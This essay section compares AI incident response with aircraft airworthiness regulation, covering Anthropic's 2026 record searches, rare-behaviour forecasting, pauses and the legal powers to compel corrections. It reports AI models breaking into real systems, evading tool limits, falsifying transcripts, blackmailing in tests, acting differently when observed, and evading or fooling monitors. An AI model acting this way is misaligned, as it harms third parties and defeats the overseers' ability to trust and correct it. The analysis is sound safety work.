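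A quick fix helps only once somebody knows about the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using its models for work outside their assignments. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but this route to the models had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

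### Searching old records

When UPS inspected its other MD-11s after the Louisville crash, it found displaced bearing races on three of them. AI developers can do something similar by searching their logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began such a search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

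| Records searched | What Anthropic found | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | models had broken into the systems of three organisations | about three months for the earliest |
| a set of transcripts that the first search missed | a fourth break-in, from January 2026 | about seven months |
| about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | the same four cases and none as severe | |
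| tests with deliberate internet access, among others | less serious cases, including the false police tip and the visa forms | two months or more |

The first search found three cases in a day. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could initially reach had noticed the intrusion. It found the fourth case only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently.

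In the largest search, software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. Anthropic reports that Claude then reviewed those. As with OpenAI's breach, the developer's own model did much of the reading.

In October, Anthropic disclosed the less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had submitted forms on real websites, exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of these cases may have gone unnoticed for much longer than the police tip. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official dated 19 of the 20 visa applications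 to August 2025. That would mean a delay of about 13 months, though other accounts suggest a later date.

Anthropic's search is better documented than its competitors'. OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. But an outside laboratory, Transluce, spotted a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents apparently linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Google took about four months to confirm its own model's breach in May.

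These searches have one advantage over aircraft inspections because transcripts show what a model did months ago, while an inspection shows a part as it is today. But no regulator ordered the searches, set their scope or checked whether they were complete, and Anthropic's first attempt missed a break-in. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, again asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, a question Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed.

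### Checking a fix

Rolling back a model fixes a fault only if the earlier version lacks it. Otherwise the developer has to restrict what the model can do or retrain it, and retraining can unintentionally change other behaviour.

Jan Betley and colleagues measured such a side effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by further training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often a well-meant correction goes wrong, but it does show that testing only the behaviour a developer set out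 to change isn't enough.

AI investigators can replay a failure in ways that aircraft engineers can't. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the new text suggested that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer statement of which systems were off limits might have prevented that incident. But Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, continued to act harmfully despite stronger signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

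Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tried newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet. Pressure can crack an aircraft cabin in a water tank as it does in flight, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

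Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to dismiss evidence of real harm. It suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, and adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem in an experiment. This evidence is useful, but a developer can't be confident that it has removed a fault without knowing why the fault arose.

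Controls outside the model are easier to check because engineers don't need to understand the model's reasoning to test, for example, whether a network connection is closed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably blocked the kinds of action involved in the incidents. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated.

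### Released weights and short service lives

Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them. It can publish a corrected version, but users can ignore it, just as aircraft operators can ignore a service bulletin. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open model.

Regulators can use national aircraft registers to find out who must correct an airliner, but nobody keeps a similar register of downloaded model weights. People can copy, modify and share AI software across borders, which makes nuclear-style verification nearly impossible, according to Regroup Playbook. A website can delete a model and a cloud company can refuse to run it, but private copies will keep working. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them to remove a safeguard.

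Released weights do help investigators in one way, because outside researchers can keep an exact copy of a model that failed and run it years later without the developer's permission.

A hosted model, by contrast, may be out of date before anyone finishes studying it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. By September 2026, Anthropic had not examined its January incident as closely as the other three, partly because it involved an early version of an older model that had been trained differently.

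An investigation that takes a year can still protect an airliner type for decades. If an AI model is used for only a few months, the findings will mainly benefit its successors, but they may still be valuable because developers reuse training data and methods. Anthropic found the same biased reasoning, though at a declining rate, across several of its released models. The way a developer trains its models may therefore be the closest equivalent of an aircraft's type design, even though each new model has different weights.

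### Forecasting rare behaviour

FAA engineers can estimate the risk from a fault across a fleet and compare it with a guideline. An AI developer needs a similar estimate because a released model may answer billions of queries a day, while a typical test contains hundreds or thousands. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use these smaller tests to forecast how often rare behaviors will appear at the scale of deployment.

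A model can give different answers to the same query. It may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The paper calls the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Most queries have a very low p, so the risk comes largely from the few with the highest p.

To forecast how high p will go in a larger set of queries, the method gives each query a score:

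score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability, p. The size of ln p therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

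Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the forecast uses two points instead of ten.

| Queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

If testers asked each of the 1,000 queries only once, they would almost certainly see no sign of the risk. The method detects it by measuring very low probabilities. For a specific sentence, researchers can multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to each word in turn. For broader behaviours, they have to sample many answers to each query, which takes more computation.

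Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method did so in 72 percent.

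They also tested whether different system prompts would make a model choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the model prefer the bad option, the average error was 14 points. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently when it can act.

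The method assumes that queries in the test and in later use come from the same distribution, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase.

The first assumption failed in the Claude incidents. Anthropic had never tested Claude on a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within its limits. More precise forecasts from the old tests would not have helped, just as a better formula would not have corrected the 737 MAX forecast, which relied on a wrong assumption about pilots.

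Jones and colleagues also suggest applying the method to live use, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. The FAA sets compliance times in a similar way. But someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the FAA's threshold of three expected deaths. OpenAI's managers judged the sycophantic GPT-4o's behaviour bad enough to justify withdrawing it, but another company could have left the same model in use.

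### Pauses and a forced shutdown

Some AI developers have paused their own work, much as UPS grounded its MD-11s before the FAA ordered it to. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, the day it began searching its records and before it had confirmed any break-in. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI isolated the research model involved in its own incident and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked safeguards, according to Casar's letter.

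These pauses targeted the right activities, because the break-ins happened during tests of models running without their usual safeguards. But the FAA's order bound every MD-11 operator under its authority, while the AI companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind competitors, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short. Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished its review.

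The closest thing to a compulsory grounding came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* (2026). PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

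The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn almost immediately. But the order restricted who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to correct a fault in them, so it is a poor precedent for an AI equivalent of an airworthiness directive.

### Who can compel a correction

The European Union has the broadest power over released models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk identified by an evaluation, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

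For a hosted model, a recall could work much like an airworthiness directive, at least within the EU. For released weights, the Commission could stop the developer from distributing them further, but it would have no practical way to delete the copies people already have. The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers an unreleased research model like the one in OpenAI's breach.

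The US government has mostly relied on requests and public pressure. An executive order on voluntary model reviews explicitly ruled out a mandatory licensing system, according to the Miami Herald. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House said companies must repair harm and prevent repeat failures, but it did not specify a penalty for failing to report. The federal guidance that followed calls for stronger controls before a system resumes operation after an incident, as Hoefer notes, but it is voluntary.

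The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill introduced in the House on 23 July, would go further. It would require audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company that made it, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The initial order could last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only after a new finding.

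That would be more like the power to ground aircraft than the power to order repairs. The bill defines a catastrophe as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The FAA can order a repair when it expects a few deaths over a fleet's remaining life. A sycophantic chatbot would almost certainly fall below the bill's threshold, and so might an agent that breaks into a company without injuring anyone.

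The bill's future is uncertain. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

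Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for measures such as mandatory kill switches, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

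### Whether small failures come first

Even a regulator with strong powers needs a warning before a disaster. With AI, it will get one only if dangerous behaviour first appears in mild, visible forms.

There is some evidence that it does. Before Anthropic discovered the break-ins, it had published milder examples of both faults it later identified in them: reasoning biased towards finishing a task, and recklessness in pursuing it. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. In the link-shortening cases, which also did little damage, a model also got around a limit to finish its task.

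In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Biased reasoning has declined in its newer models, which suggests that developers can reduce a fault once they have seen it.

But these examples don't show that the mild forms came first, because the earliest break-in happened in January, before Anthropic released Mythos Preview or Fable 5. The examples also didn't lead Anthropic to search for break-ins. It did that only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. Airlines have had the same trouble with near misses that don't look dangerous.

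Other evidence suggests that some warnings may be misleading or missing. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts.

Corrections could make this worse. If a developer trains a model against the misbehaviour a monitor catches, the model may learn to behave well or to misbehave only where the monitor doesn't look. The monitor would raise fewer alarms either way. Anthropic now says it has fully removed a tendency to blackmail people that Claude had shown in tests, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Better training could explain why Claude no longer does this in tests,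 but Claude could also be recognising the tests.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If they do, a dangerous act should have a small but measurable probability in tests, and methods like that of Jones and colleagues can estimate how often it will occur at scale. But if a model acts dangerously only when it has a real opportunity and expects to succeed, the measured probability of that act in tests could be close to zero at any scale. Aviation has never had to solve this problem, because a crack in a wing grows whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

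The incidents of 2026 support the more hopeful view for current models, whose failures have mostly been clumsy and easy to find once someone looked. That is a good reason to search records and correct small faults now. The incidents are much weaker evidence about future models that are better at recognising tests. If such a model could cause irreversible harm, its developer shouldn't treat a clean record as proof of safety.
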